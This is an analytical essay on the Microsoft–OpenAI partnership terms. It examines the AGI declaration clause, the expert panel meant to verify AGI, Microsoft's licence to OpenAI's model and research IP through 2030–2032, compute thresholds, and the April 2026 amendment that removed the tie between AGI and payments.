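But Microsoft had good reasons to doubt that OpenAI would actually declare AGI. A coding agent probably did not meet the Charter's definition, for the reasons given earlier. Altman had also made a declaration harder to defend by telling reporters, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, that the model still lacked something important because it could not keep learning after its release. Microsoft's lawyers would surely have quoted this if the board had declared AGI soon afterwards.

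Declaring AGI would also have put OpenAI's restructuring at risk, and the SoftBank financing with it, because Microsoft could have withheld its consent. Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models and some expertise, since the 2023 agreement let it place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee.

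A threat to declare AGI in 2025 was not very credible, because a declaration would have hurt OpenAI at least as much as Microsoft. The threat would have been more serious after OpenAI restructured, when it would have needed Microsoft's consent less urgently and might have had a system that many experts would call AGI. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to get the clause changed before it approved the restructuring. OpenAI had a reason to agree, since it would give up a power it could hardly use that year in return for consent it needed immediately.

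Treating a declaration of AGI as a bargaining tool also risked making it less credible. The board was supposed to serve the nonprofit's mission when deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI. After reports that executives had discussed using a declaration against Microsoft, outsiders would have had reason to doubt the board's motives even if it made the declaration sincerely.

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025 that gave them 45 days to agree on final terms. The memorandum allowed Microsoft to exchange its capped claim for ordinary shares in the restructured company and set its stake at 32.5 percent, which later fell to 27 percent as new investors came in.

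Microsoft's and OpenAI's bankers had disagreed widely about what OpenAI was worth, according to court filings reported by GeekWire. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A low valuation helped Microsoft because its capped claim would then be a larger share of the company. If that claim was worth $50 billion, for example, it would be a third of a company worth $150 billion but only about 14 percent of one worth $353 billion.

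The final agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. This left the profit test without an obvious threshold, because there was no longer a maximum return to use in the calculation. The companies announced the agreement on 28 October, two days after the 45 days ran out. It addressed the dispute over declaring AGI by requiring an expert panel to verify any declaration.

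## How the expert panel was to verify AGI

Under the October 2025 agreement, once OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Microsoft and OpenAI described this new procedure in one sentence of their joint announcement. Several of Microsoft's rights would end after verification. The panel probably never met, because OpenAI is not known to have declared AGI before the April 2026 amendment removed the main financial reason to do so.

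The companies did not say who at OpenAI had to declare AGI. Under the original contract, it was the nonprofit's board. After the restructuring, it could have been either the foundation's board or the company's.

### What verification would have ended

The companies tied five terms to AGI, but not all five had the same trigger. The last row of this table lists the term that AGI would not have ended.

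| Term | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP | "AGI" |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | "AGI" |
| Research IP (confidential development methods) | Verification, or the end of 2030 if that came first |
| Revenue share | Verification |
| Compute thresholds on AGI models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP | Declaration |
| Model and product IP | The end of 2032, with or without AGI |

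Losing exclusivity is much less serious than losing a licence. After verification, Microsoft could have kept using OpenAI's models, including those built after AGI, but OpenAI could also have licensed them to Amazon or Google. Microsoft would also have kept its 27 percent stake, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services did not depend on AGI.

It is unclear whether exclusivity "until AGI" would have ended when OpenAI declared AGI or when the panel verified it. Suppose OpenAI declared AGI in March and the panel verified it in September. The revenue share would clearly have run until September. But if OpenAI had licensed the system to Amazon in June, Microsoft could have called that a breach, and OpenAI could have replied that AGI had existed since March. The investor Brad Gerstner treated verification as the trigger when he interviewed Altman and Nadella on his podcast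 BG2, in *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special* (2025). That seems the most sensible reading, since otherwise OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity without waiting for the panel.

Gerstner also thought that Azure's exclusivity would last until 2032 if nobody verified AGI first. Altman corrected him, saying that the exclusivity ran through 2030 and covered "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests.

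### What a declaration was worth

*OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) noted that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. If that revenue were, for illustration, $30 billion a year, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $6 billion a year. Verification a year earlier would therefore save it $6 billion, and a panel that took three months to decide would cost it $1.5 billion.

This ignores the October agreement's longer payment schedule, whose length the companies did not specify. OpenAI might have kept paying instalments for earlier years after verification, which would have delayed some of the saving.

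OpenAI might have had reason to declare AGI even when it expected the panel to reject the claim. If it had a 10 percent chance of persuading the panel a year early, the expected saving in the example would be $600 million, far more than the cost of preparing a case. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, described similar incentives under the original clause. OpenAI wanted to announce AGI as soon as possible, and Microsoft wanted to make that harder. The panel left both incentives in place and gave the companies new things to dispute, such as who sat on the panel and what evidence its members saw.

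OpenAI also had reasons to wait before declaring AGI. It relied on Microsoft to reach customers, and Altman told Gerstner that OpenAI would still want Microsoft's help with distribution even if it had superintelligence tomorrow. A refusal by the panel would have been embarrassing. A declaration would also have lifted the compute thresholds on Microsoft at once, while Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's research methods until the panel decided. For those weeks or months, OpenAI would have had less protection against Microsoft as a competitor than before it declared.

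### The rules nobody published

The companies never published who would sit on the panel, who would appoint it, what evidence it would see, how it would vote, how long it would have to decide, whether either company could appeal, or which definition of AGI it would apply. Ars Technica's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that the companies had not disclosed the members or how they would be selected. OpenAI declined to give Field further details.

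There is a little evidence on two of these points. On a friendly podcast, Gerstner told Altman and Nadella that, as he understood it, they would "basically select a jury" that had to decide fairly quickly. Gerstner held shares in OpenAI, so he may have known more than the public did. Neither man corrected him, but their silence is weak evidence of what the contract said.

If both companies did choose the members, they might have used a common method from commercial arbitration, in which each side appoints one person and those two choose a chair. Each side tends to appoint somebody sympathetic, so the chair's opinion matters most. Microsoft could easily have found a sceptic. Nadella had told investors that week that nobody was close to AGI, according to Gerstner. Finding a neutral chair would have been harder, since many leading AI researchers have worked for an AI company, own shares in one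 or depend on one for funding.

The rules of evidence could have decided the outcome too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects test results for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system works out unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. If the panel had no rule on who arranged the tests, each company could have submitted a different one of these scores.

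The panel might also have needed to know which system it was judging. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society notes that a single system may not be able to do everything that several can do together. This matters if the panel had to apply the 2019 definition, which refers to a single system. If OpenAI had based its declaration on an internal model, the panel would also have needed access to that unreleased model.

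US courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision just because the arbitrator got the facts wrong, and they often treat an agreed expert's answer to a technical question as binding too. So unless the contract provided for an appeal, the losing company probably could not have overturned the panel's decision without showing something like fraud or serious bias.

### "Unchanged" in February 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that the announcements did not alter their own agreement (OpenAI, 2026). They said the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were "unchanged".

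The sentence does confirm that the contract contained a definition, which critics had reason to question. A few months earlier, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* had complained that there was no clear definition and no information about criteria. By contrast, TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* described AGI under the deal as a formal milestone requiring a system that could think across domains and learn independently, though the companies had announced no such criteria.

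In their February statement, the companies called the definition "unchanged" but did not say what it was. They were comparing their terms with the ones they had shared in October 2025, so the definition could still have differed from the one in the 2019 contract. The Charter's wording is the best guess, because the profit test of 2023 no longer had an obvious threshold and no other definition from the contract is public. But the companies could also have written a new definition in October.

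### Four difficult cases

If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had refused to verify it, the revenue share and Microsoft's access to research IP would have continued, and presumably so would exclusivity. But the compute thresholds applied only "prior to AGI being declared". Under a literal reading, a declaration the panel rejected would still have freed Microsoft from those limits. OpenAI would have argued that "declared" meant declared correctly, and a judge might well have agreed, but each declaration would have carried the risk of freeing Microsoft from the limits.

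It is also unclear how often OpenAI could have asked a panel to verify AGI. OpenAI releases new models every few months, so without a waiting period it could have submitted each one until a panel agreed. A refusal would not have stopped OpenAI from publicly claiming to have built AGI, since the panel's decision mattered only between the two companies.

Under the procedure the companies announced, the panel verified OpenAI's declarations of AGI. It could therefore reject a premature declaration, but it could not act if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it. Microsoft would have had little reason to object in that case, because it would have kept its exclusivity, research access and income.

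In September 2026, after Microsoft and OpenAI had cut the link between AGI and the revenue share, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters at the release that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes the exchange from the technology site The New Stack.

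Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's remark would have started an argument about whether a president's opinion at a press briefing counted as a declaration by OpenAI. It probably would not have counted if the power to declare AGI still belonged to a board. He might also have been using a different definition from the contract's. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is looser than the Charter's and does not mention paid work. Informal claims like this would have let OpenAI get publicity for AGI without submitting evidence to the panel.

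A deadlocked panel would have favoured Microsoft. The revenue share and research access continued until the panel verified AGI, so failing to decide would have had the same effect as refusing to verify, at least until research access ran out at the end of 2030. In the earlier example, deadlock would have cost OpenAI $500 million a month. A member who wanted to help Microsoft could have done so just by prolonging the debate.

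The voting rule could have made deadlock likely or rare. If each of five experts had an 80 percent chance of being convinced, independently of the others, the panel would verify AGI about 94 percent of the time under a three-vote rule, but only about 33 percent of the time if all five had to agree. Real experts would influence one another, so the gap would probably be smaller, but OpenAI and Microsoft would still have had good reason to bargain hard over the rule.

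The experts might also disagree about what AGI means. AGI Society states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for it and lists proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. One of the newer ones, by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Experts could have cited Astra's results both for and against calling it AGI. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a system operates a computer.

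A definition in the contract would have narrowed this disagreement, because the experts would have had to apply it instead of their own. It would not have ended it. Suppose three experts use the 2019 wording and split it into two conditions:

| Expert | Highly autonomous? | Outperforms humans at most valuable work? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
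| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel refuses to verify AGI by two votes to one if it votes on whether the system is AGI, but verifies it if it votes on each condition separately, because both conditions pass by two to one. The members hold the same views in either case. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and courts with several judges also face it. A contract can avoid the problem by specifying what the panel votes on, but the companies have not published whether theirs did.

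Verification would also be difficult if AGI arrives gradually. Altman said on a livestream in October 2025 that its arrival would be a process over several years, and that OpenAI was already in the middle of it. OpenAI had written that March that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The Decoder contrasted this view with a contract that works like a switch. Experts who fully agreed with Altman could still have disagreed by a year or more about when AGI had been reached.

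### Was the panel better than the board?

The best argument for the panel is that it prevented OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had achieved AGI. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) called the panel a win for Microsoft for this reason. Field thought outside input made sense because a declaration of AGI could have a huge effect on financial markets. TechRadar welcomed the panel as at least some outside check on OpenAI, but said it was "not quite real accountability". Altman and Nadella both told Gerstner that having a process was a good idea.

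The panel would probably have rejected the AGI declaration that OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed making on the basis of a coding agent. It would also have helped OpenAI, because Microsoft would have found it much harder to attack a declaration as bad faith once outside experts had verified it.

The Decoder argued that, without public standards or independent oversight, the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. Its shorter piece, *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, said that AGI had become a label to apply or withdraw whenever convenient. This goes a bit too far, because a panel with independent members would have stopped either company from applying the label alone. But it could not have stopped them from acting together, because they could change the contract whenever they both wanted to, and they did so six months later.

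A different objection is that the panel took the final decision on AGI away from a nonprofit board. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, and the companies disclosed no such duty for the panel's members. Musk's lawyers made a broader version of this complaint in 2026, when they argued while cross-examining Nadella that Microsoft had gained increasing control over OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology developed after AGI and that the 2025 restructuring gave it one, Piedmont Exedra reported.

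That testimony suggests that the board lost more from extending Microsoft's licence than from the panel. Even if the panel had unanimously verified AGI on the day OpenAI declared it, Microsoft would still have had rights to the AGI system through 2032. Under the 2019 terms, the board alone could have excluded the system from Microsoft's licence.

The panel took away the board's freedom to declare AGI early as a precaution. A board worried about safety might have wanted to do so before most experts agreed, to keep Microsoft from getting a powerful system. A panel that judged only whether the system was AGI would have had to reject such a declaration, just as it would have rejected one made for money. By then, though, an early declaration could no longer have kept the model itself from Microsoft, and at most could have protected OpenAI's research methods.

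## What Microsoft may use, and until when

The October 2025 agreement set an end date for Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, because reaching AGI would no longer end it. Microsoft's rights to model and product IP run through 2032, while its rights to research IP were to end after 2030, or sooner if the expert panel verified AGI. The licence did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

These classes apply clearly enough to a model that OpenAI sells, but much less clearly to one it keeps for its own use, which may be its most capable model.

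### What comes with a model

In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that a model's architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code are not research IP and that Microsoft keeps its rights to them.

The architecture is the model's design, such as how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect. Someone with only the architecture can build the model's structure but still has to train it, which is the expensive part. Training produces the weights, which hold almost everything the model has learned. A company with both can run the model on its own computers, copy it and alter it.

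Inference code is the software that runs a finished model to answer requests. Microsoft could write its own, but OpenAI's version might serve many more customers per chip. Fine-tuning code trains a finished model further on new examples, for instance to make it better at reading contracts.

Most of OpenAI's customers can only send text to its API and receive text back, and OpenAI can change the model or close their accounts. Microsoft, by contrast, can run its own copy of the model while its licence lasts.

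Nadella described one use of this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Microsoft had taken a GPT model, taught it to use Excel's own tools and built it into Office. The agent can read the formula in a cell and correct its own mistakes, while an outside program might receive only a picture of the spreadsheet. He also planned "mid-training runs", which train a model further on a large body of new data before the final tuning.

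Microsoft can also use the weights for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Suppose an OpenAI model continues the sentence "The invoice is", and gives "overdue" a probability of 60 percent and "attached" 30 percent. An API customer would usually see only the word "overdue". Microsoft can see all the probabilities, so the model it is training can learn more from each example. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, recorded after Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, Nadella said that some of its performance gains came from distilling OpenAI's models at the very end of training. "We have all the OpenAI IP," he explained.

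Nadella was less exact about how long Microsoft's access would last. When the interviewer said the clock was ticking on it, he replied that five years remained, though he later gave the date as 2032. In mid-2026, the licence to models and products had about six and a half years left, and access to research IP had at most four and a half. Five years matches neither, so he was probably rounding.

The companies have not explained what happens to Microsoft's own products when the licence ends. Microsoft would presumably have to stop using any copy of an OpenAI model, as well as the Excel agent, which runs on a modified version of OpenAI's weights. A distilled model is a harder case because it has its own weights, but Microsoft used OpenAI's model to train them. Contracts often deal with this by defining which later works count as derived from the licensed one. Whether distilled models count could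 be worth a lot to Microsoft in 2033.

### "With appropriate safety guardrails"

Microsoft's rights through 2032 include models that OpenAI builds after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what the guardrails were, who would decide whether they were appropriate, or what would happen if they were missing.

If the phrase refers to the model itself, OpenAI might have to supply a version that refuses dangerous requests, or Microsoft might have to keep such protections in place. The phrase could also refer to Microsoft's conduct, such as guarding the weights against theft and checking who uses the model.

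Suppose OpenAI sells a post-AGI model that refuses to help design viruses. Microsoft wants to fine-tune its copy for a drug company, whose scientists have good reasons to ask about viruses. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. If the guardrails are part of the model, Microsoft may have to keep the refusals or restore equally good ones. If they concern Microsoft's conduct, vetting the scientists and monitoring what they ask might be enough.

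It also matters whether the guardrails are a condition of the licence or a duty under it. If they are a condition, Microsoft has no right to the model until they are in place, and OpenAI could refuse to hand it over. If they are a duty, Microsoft gets the model first and breaches the contract if it then fails to put them in place. The Decoder described the rights as having "safety requirements attached", which fits either reading.

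A court would probably read "appropriate" as something like "reasonable in the circumstances", so the phrase has some force. But it is weak protection for something as powerful as AGI, and the companies applied the guardrails only to models built after AGI. They announced no equivalent for a pre-AGI model that could help someone make a weapon. After the April 2026 amendment, Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. If he was right, it is also hard to say when a model becomes "post-AGI" and the guardrails start to apply.

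### The methods behind the models

Research IP covers knowledge that isn't apparent from a finished model. It might include how OpenAI selects its training data, how it rewards a model for good reasoning, and which experiments failed. Microsoft could run a model without this knowledge but would struggle to build its successor.

Microsoft had trouble getting such knowledge even when it had a right to it. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* relays The Information's account that Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft hired in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work, tried to replicate OpenAI's models. He complained for weeks, including to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations. By this account, OpenAI shared information selectively, and Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as "chain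 of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. The account reflects Microsoft's grievances, and OpenAI may have thought it was sharing everything it owed. Still, methods are easier to hold back than weights, because Microsoft would notice a missing file of weights but might never hear of an experiment that OpenAI's researchers did not mention.

Microsoft learns other methods through people. Nadella testified that Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" as part of the deals, Piedmont Exedra reported, and Microsoft has the right to place its own staff inside OpenAI. When the research licence ends, those engineers will still remember what they learned. Technology contracts differ on whether staff may keep using what they remember, and the companies have not published which approach they took.

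The end of the research licence would matter most for methods that OpenAI invents after it ends. If OpenAI found a much cheaper training method in 2031, Microsoft could use the resulting models through 2032 but would have no right to learn how OpenAI made them.

### Models that OpenAI keeps for itself

The companies defined research IP as confidential methods, but included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". In the next sentence, they wrote that "research IP does not include" architecture or weights. Since a model consists mostly of its architecture and weights, it is unclear what Microsoft gets if OpenAI builds a model only for its own researchers.

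OpenAI has said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. If OpenAI never meant to sell that model, it would seem to fall into this class.

The answer may depend on two words. The sentence about weights opens with "Beyond that", which can mean "apart from that" or "in addition". OpenAI's copy has a comma after the phrase, while Microsoft's copy does not, and neither does the version filed with the US securities regulator, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. The comma does not settle the meaning, and press releases are rarely drafted as carefully as contracts. The wording could work in at least three ways:

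| What the wording could mean | Microsoft's rights through 2030, if no panel verifies AGI | Microsoft's rights in 2031 and 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Research IP covers the whole internal model, including its weights | The model and the methods behind it | None, unless OpenAI releases the model |
| Research IP covers only the methods, and the weights count as model IP | The model and the methods behind it | The model, but not the methods |
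| Research IP covers only the methods, and model IP covers only models that OpenAI sells | The methods, but not the model | None, unless OpenAI releases the model |

The most natural interpretation is that research IP covers the whole internal model. "Beyond that" then means "apart from internal models", which makes the two sentences consistent. On this reading, research IP includes the weights of internal models but not those of any other model. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that, like this one, gives effect to every part of a contract.

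The companies' wording supports treating every model's weights as model IP, because they listed weights without qualification and added that Microsoft "retains" its rights to them. The Decoder also read the wording broadly, describing architectures and weights as exceptions where Microsoft still has rights, although it did not discuss internal models. But little is left of an internal model without its architecture or weights. If research IP included only the methods, the companies would have had little reason to mention internal models.

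The last possibility, that Microsoft gets only the methods, has some support from Altman's testimony that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialises. But his statement does not rule out Microsoft running an internal model in its own laboratory without offering it to anyone.

The supercomputing specialist Lockwood also found the distinction unclear, and asked whether Microsoft has rights to both kinds of IP on different terms. That is probably right for most models. Under either of the first two interpretations, Microsoft's licence would cover an internal model until the end of 2030, though a right to use a model does not necessarily include a right to receive a copy. After that, the interpretations differ. Suppose that in 2031 OpenAI has an internal model that does AI research better than anything it sells. Microsoft would have no claim to it if the whole model is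 research IP, but could use it for two more years if the weights are model IP.

The word "intended" creates another problem, because intentions change. If OpenAI trained a model in 2030 to sell to customers, then decided in 2031 to use it only for research, it could call the model internal, and Microsoft could not use it. Microsoft could reply that OpenAI intended it for customers when it built the model. The reverse case is simpler, since an internal model that OpenAI later sells would presumably become model and product IP from then on.

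OpenAI could also distil a large internal model into a smaller one and sell only the smaller one. Microsoft would have rights to the smaller model through 2032, but might have no rights to the larger one after 2030. The 2032 date becomes less useful to Microsoft as OpenAI does this more often.

### Devices, chips and open weights

The companies wrote that Microsoft's rights "now exclude" OpenAI's consumer hardware, which suggests that the earlier contract included it, or at least did not clearly exclude it. The exclusion presumably covers the design of a device but not the model running on it, so if OpenAI sold a wearable assistant, Microsoft could not copy the device but could still use the model.

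Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's data centre hardware and software. According to Longport, Nadella said these rights cover all of OpenAI's system-level innovations, including chip designs, so Microsoft can draw on two hardware teams. These rights may be among the more valuable parts of the licence, because Microsoft also designs its own AI chips and runs far more than OpenAI's models on its servers.

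The agreement also let OpenAI release some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights gives everyone much of what Microsoft had paid to license exclusively, which is probably why OpenAI needed permission. OpenAI had already released two open-weight models in August 2025, so either the earlier contract allowed some releases or Microsoft had agreed to those.

OpenAI may release the weights of models that "meet requisite capability criteria", which the companies did not explain. The criteria could set a maximum capability, limiting OpenAI to releasing models well behind its best. That would protect Microsoft's investment and also help with safety, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A minimum would be stranger, though Microsoft might not have wanted its partner's name on a poor model.

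### The ban on building AGI

Until October 2025, the contract restricted both what Microsoft could use and what it could build. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030. Business Insider heard the same from a person familiar with the deal, according to an excerpt on the aggregator Briefly. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI.

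Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the agreement capped how large a model Microsoft could train. Suleyman told them the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. It may have mattered more day to day than any limit on AGI research, because engineers can count the calculations that go into training a model but may disagree about whether a project counts as AGI research.

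Much of this comes from anonymous sources, but the companies' own statements support it. In October 2025 they announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which suggests that it had not always been free to do so. In June 2026 Suleyman said that the new contract had "sort of set free" Microsoft (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*).

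Neither company has explained the ban, but it fits well with the original AGI clause. The clause would have kept OpenAI's AGI from Microsoft, but without a ban Microsoft could have used OpenAI's pre-AGI models and methods to build its own AGI. The board's power to declare AGI would have mattered much less.

### Compute thresholds

The companies replaced the ban with a narrower restriction. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said only that the thresholds were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

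"Size of systems" could mean the size of the computer or the total amount of computing. Suppose Microsoft trains one model on 100,000 chips for 100 days and another on 50,000 chips for 200 days. Both take 10 million chip-days, but a limit of 60,000 chips would block only the first. If the limit applied to the size of the computer, Microsoft could stay within it by using fewer chips for longer. Goldman and Kahn's description of the old cap is similarly ambiguous, because they define its unit as calculations per second but also relate it to the total computing used for a model.

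Engineers often estimate the total computing used to train a model, roughly, as six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model that uses 80 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 10^25 operations. If the threshold were, for illustration, 10^27 operations, Microsoft could use about a hundred times as much computing before reaching it.

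A fixed threshold also restricts Microsoft less as training gets more efficient. If Microsoft learned to build an equally good model with a quarter of the computing, the same limit would allow the equivalent of four times as much computing as before. So the thresholds may have restricted Microsoft very little by the end of 2026, unless the contract allowed them to be adjusted.

The thresholds also apply only to models that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's IP, which can be hard to identify. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft wanted models with a "clean lineage" and avoided distillation during most of its own training. A model trained this way would seem to fall outside the thresholds, but the case would be less clear for a version that Microsoft later distilled from GPT. Nadella said Microsoft wanted models that it could license to businesses and let them customise deeply, so the thresholds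 are probably not the main reason for this approach. A model with a clean lineage should also remain usable after 2032.

### Microsoft's own frontier models

Microsoft set up its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, under Suleyman. Microsoft's latest text model then ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, as the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Nadella. Nadella replied that the model had started at about 13th and was small, trained on only around 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He did not want to devote computing power to duplicating models that Microsoft could already use.

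By June 2026 Microsoft had released seven models of its own. One was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that testers preferred to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Microsoft кинула виклик конкурентам* (2026). Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Microsoft was using these models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps.

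On 15 October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion at a time. Suleyman told employees it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter as much computing to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider. He said Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models.

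That comparison shows how useful the licence is even for developing a model that isn't derived from OpenAI's. An ordinary competitor can test OpenAI's finished products, but it cannot test the base models or see what they cost to train. Microsoft can, so it knows how far behind it is and at which stage of training. It is debatable whether this counts as using OpenAI's IP "to develop AGI", because measuring a rival's model is not the same as copying it but does help engineers decide what to work on.

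Suleyman later published a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test for MAI-2 Base, apparently the same model (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. MAI-2 Base therefore trailed the newest models by at least a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Suleyman described the result as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6's base model. That is a more modest claim than the one he made to employees in October, though he may have been referring to different tests.

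In November Microsoft released seven more models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says MAI Code 2 reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price. So Microsoft was close to OpenAI on some tasks a year after the ban ended, although Suleyman had told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on that path. Microsoft still uses OpenAI's models, and Nadella has spoken of having "two frontiers", Microsoft's own and OpenAI's.

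### Did Microsoft get what the clause was meant to deny it?

According to The Decoder, the original clause was meant to stop a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. Critics can fairly object that the 2025 agreement gave Microsoft, which is such a company, rights to that technology.

At the trial, Nadella explained that Microsoft owned more of OpenAI than the nonprofit did because it had taken a risk, and he said he was proud that it had backed "a fledgling company". That risk is a good argument for a large financial return, since Microsoft could have lost its investment, but a weaker one for rights to AGI. Microsoft had accepted the same risk in 2019 in return for a capped profit and a licence that stopped at AGI. It obtained more than that in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure.

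In their joint statement, the companies gave a different defence, that they wanted to make AI's benefits "broadly accessible". The guardrails were supposed to make Microsoft's use of post-AGI models safe. Microsoft's products do reach a very large number of people, but OpenAI could have reached them by selling Microsoft access after AGI, on terms its board chose at the time, instead of promising the models years in advance.

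The word "solely" helps the companies more. OpenAI still owns its models and can sell them itself, and since April 2026 it can also license them to Microsoft's competitors, so Microsoft's rights do not give it a monopoly on AGI. The nonprofit's board lost its power to keep OpenAI's AGI from Microsoft, but it never had that power over an AGI that Microsoft built by itself. The old contract prevented such an AGI only by forbidding Microsoft to try to build one.

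## What the April 2026 amendment changed

Under the October 2025 terms, AGI would have ended both OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. The amendment of 27 April 2026 ended the exclusivity immediately and cut the link between the payments and AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft announced four main terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive.
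- OpenAI may sell all its products on any company's cloud. Azure remains its primary cloud, and new products go there first.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

OpenAI does not have to launch a product on Azure first if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrased this as "unable or unwilling", which is broader. Suppose a new product needs chips that Azure won't have for six months, and Microsoft promises to install them. Microsoft can't support the product yet, but it hasn't chosen not to. OpenAI would have to wait under the companies' wording, but could launch on Amazon's cloud at once under Foley's. The companies also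 didn't explain how long Azure's head start must last, and the term is worth little to Microsoft if a day is enough.

These still appear to be the current terms. On 28 July 2026 Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but every change in the article dates from April. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists executives as of 29 July but mentions only two recent extensions of the partnership, in October 2025 and April 2026. The companies could have made small changes without announcing them, but the July article is almost certainly a late account of the April deal.

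### How much OpenAI still has to pay

The companies did not publish the size of the cap. The best report, from The Information, put it at $38 billion, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. PitchBook and Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* give the same figure. All three may be relying on The Information, so their agreement adds little evidence.

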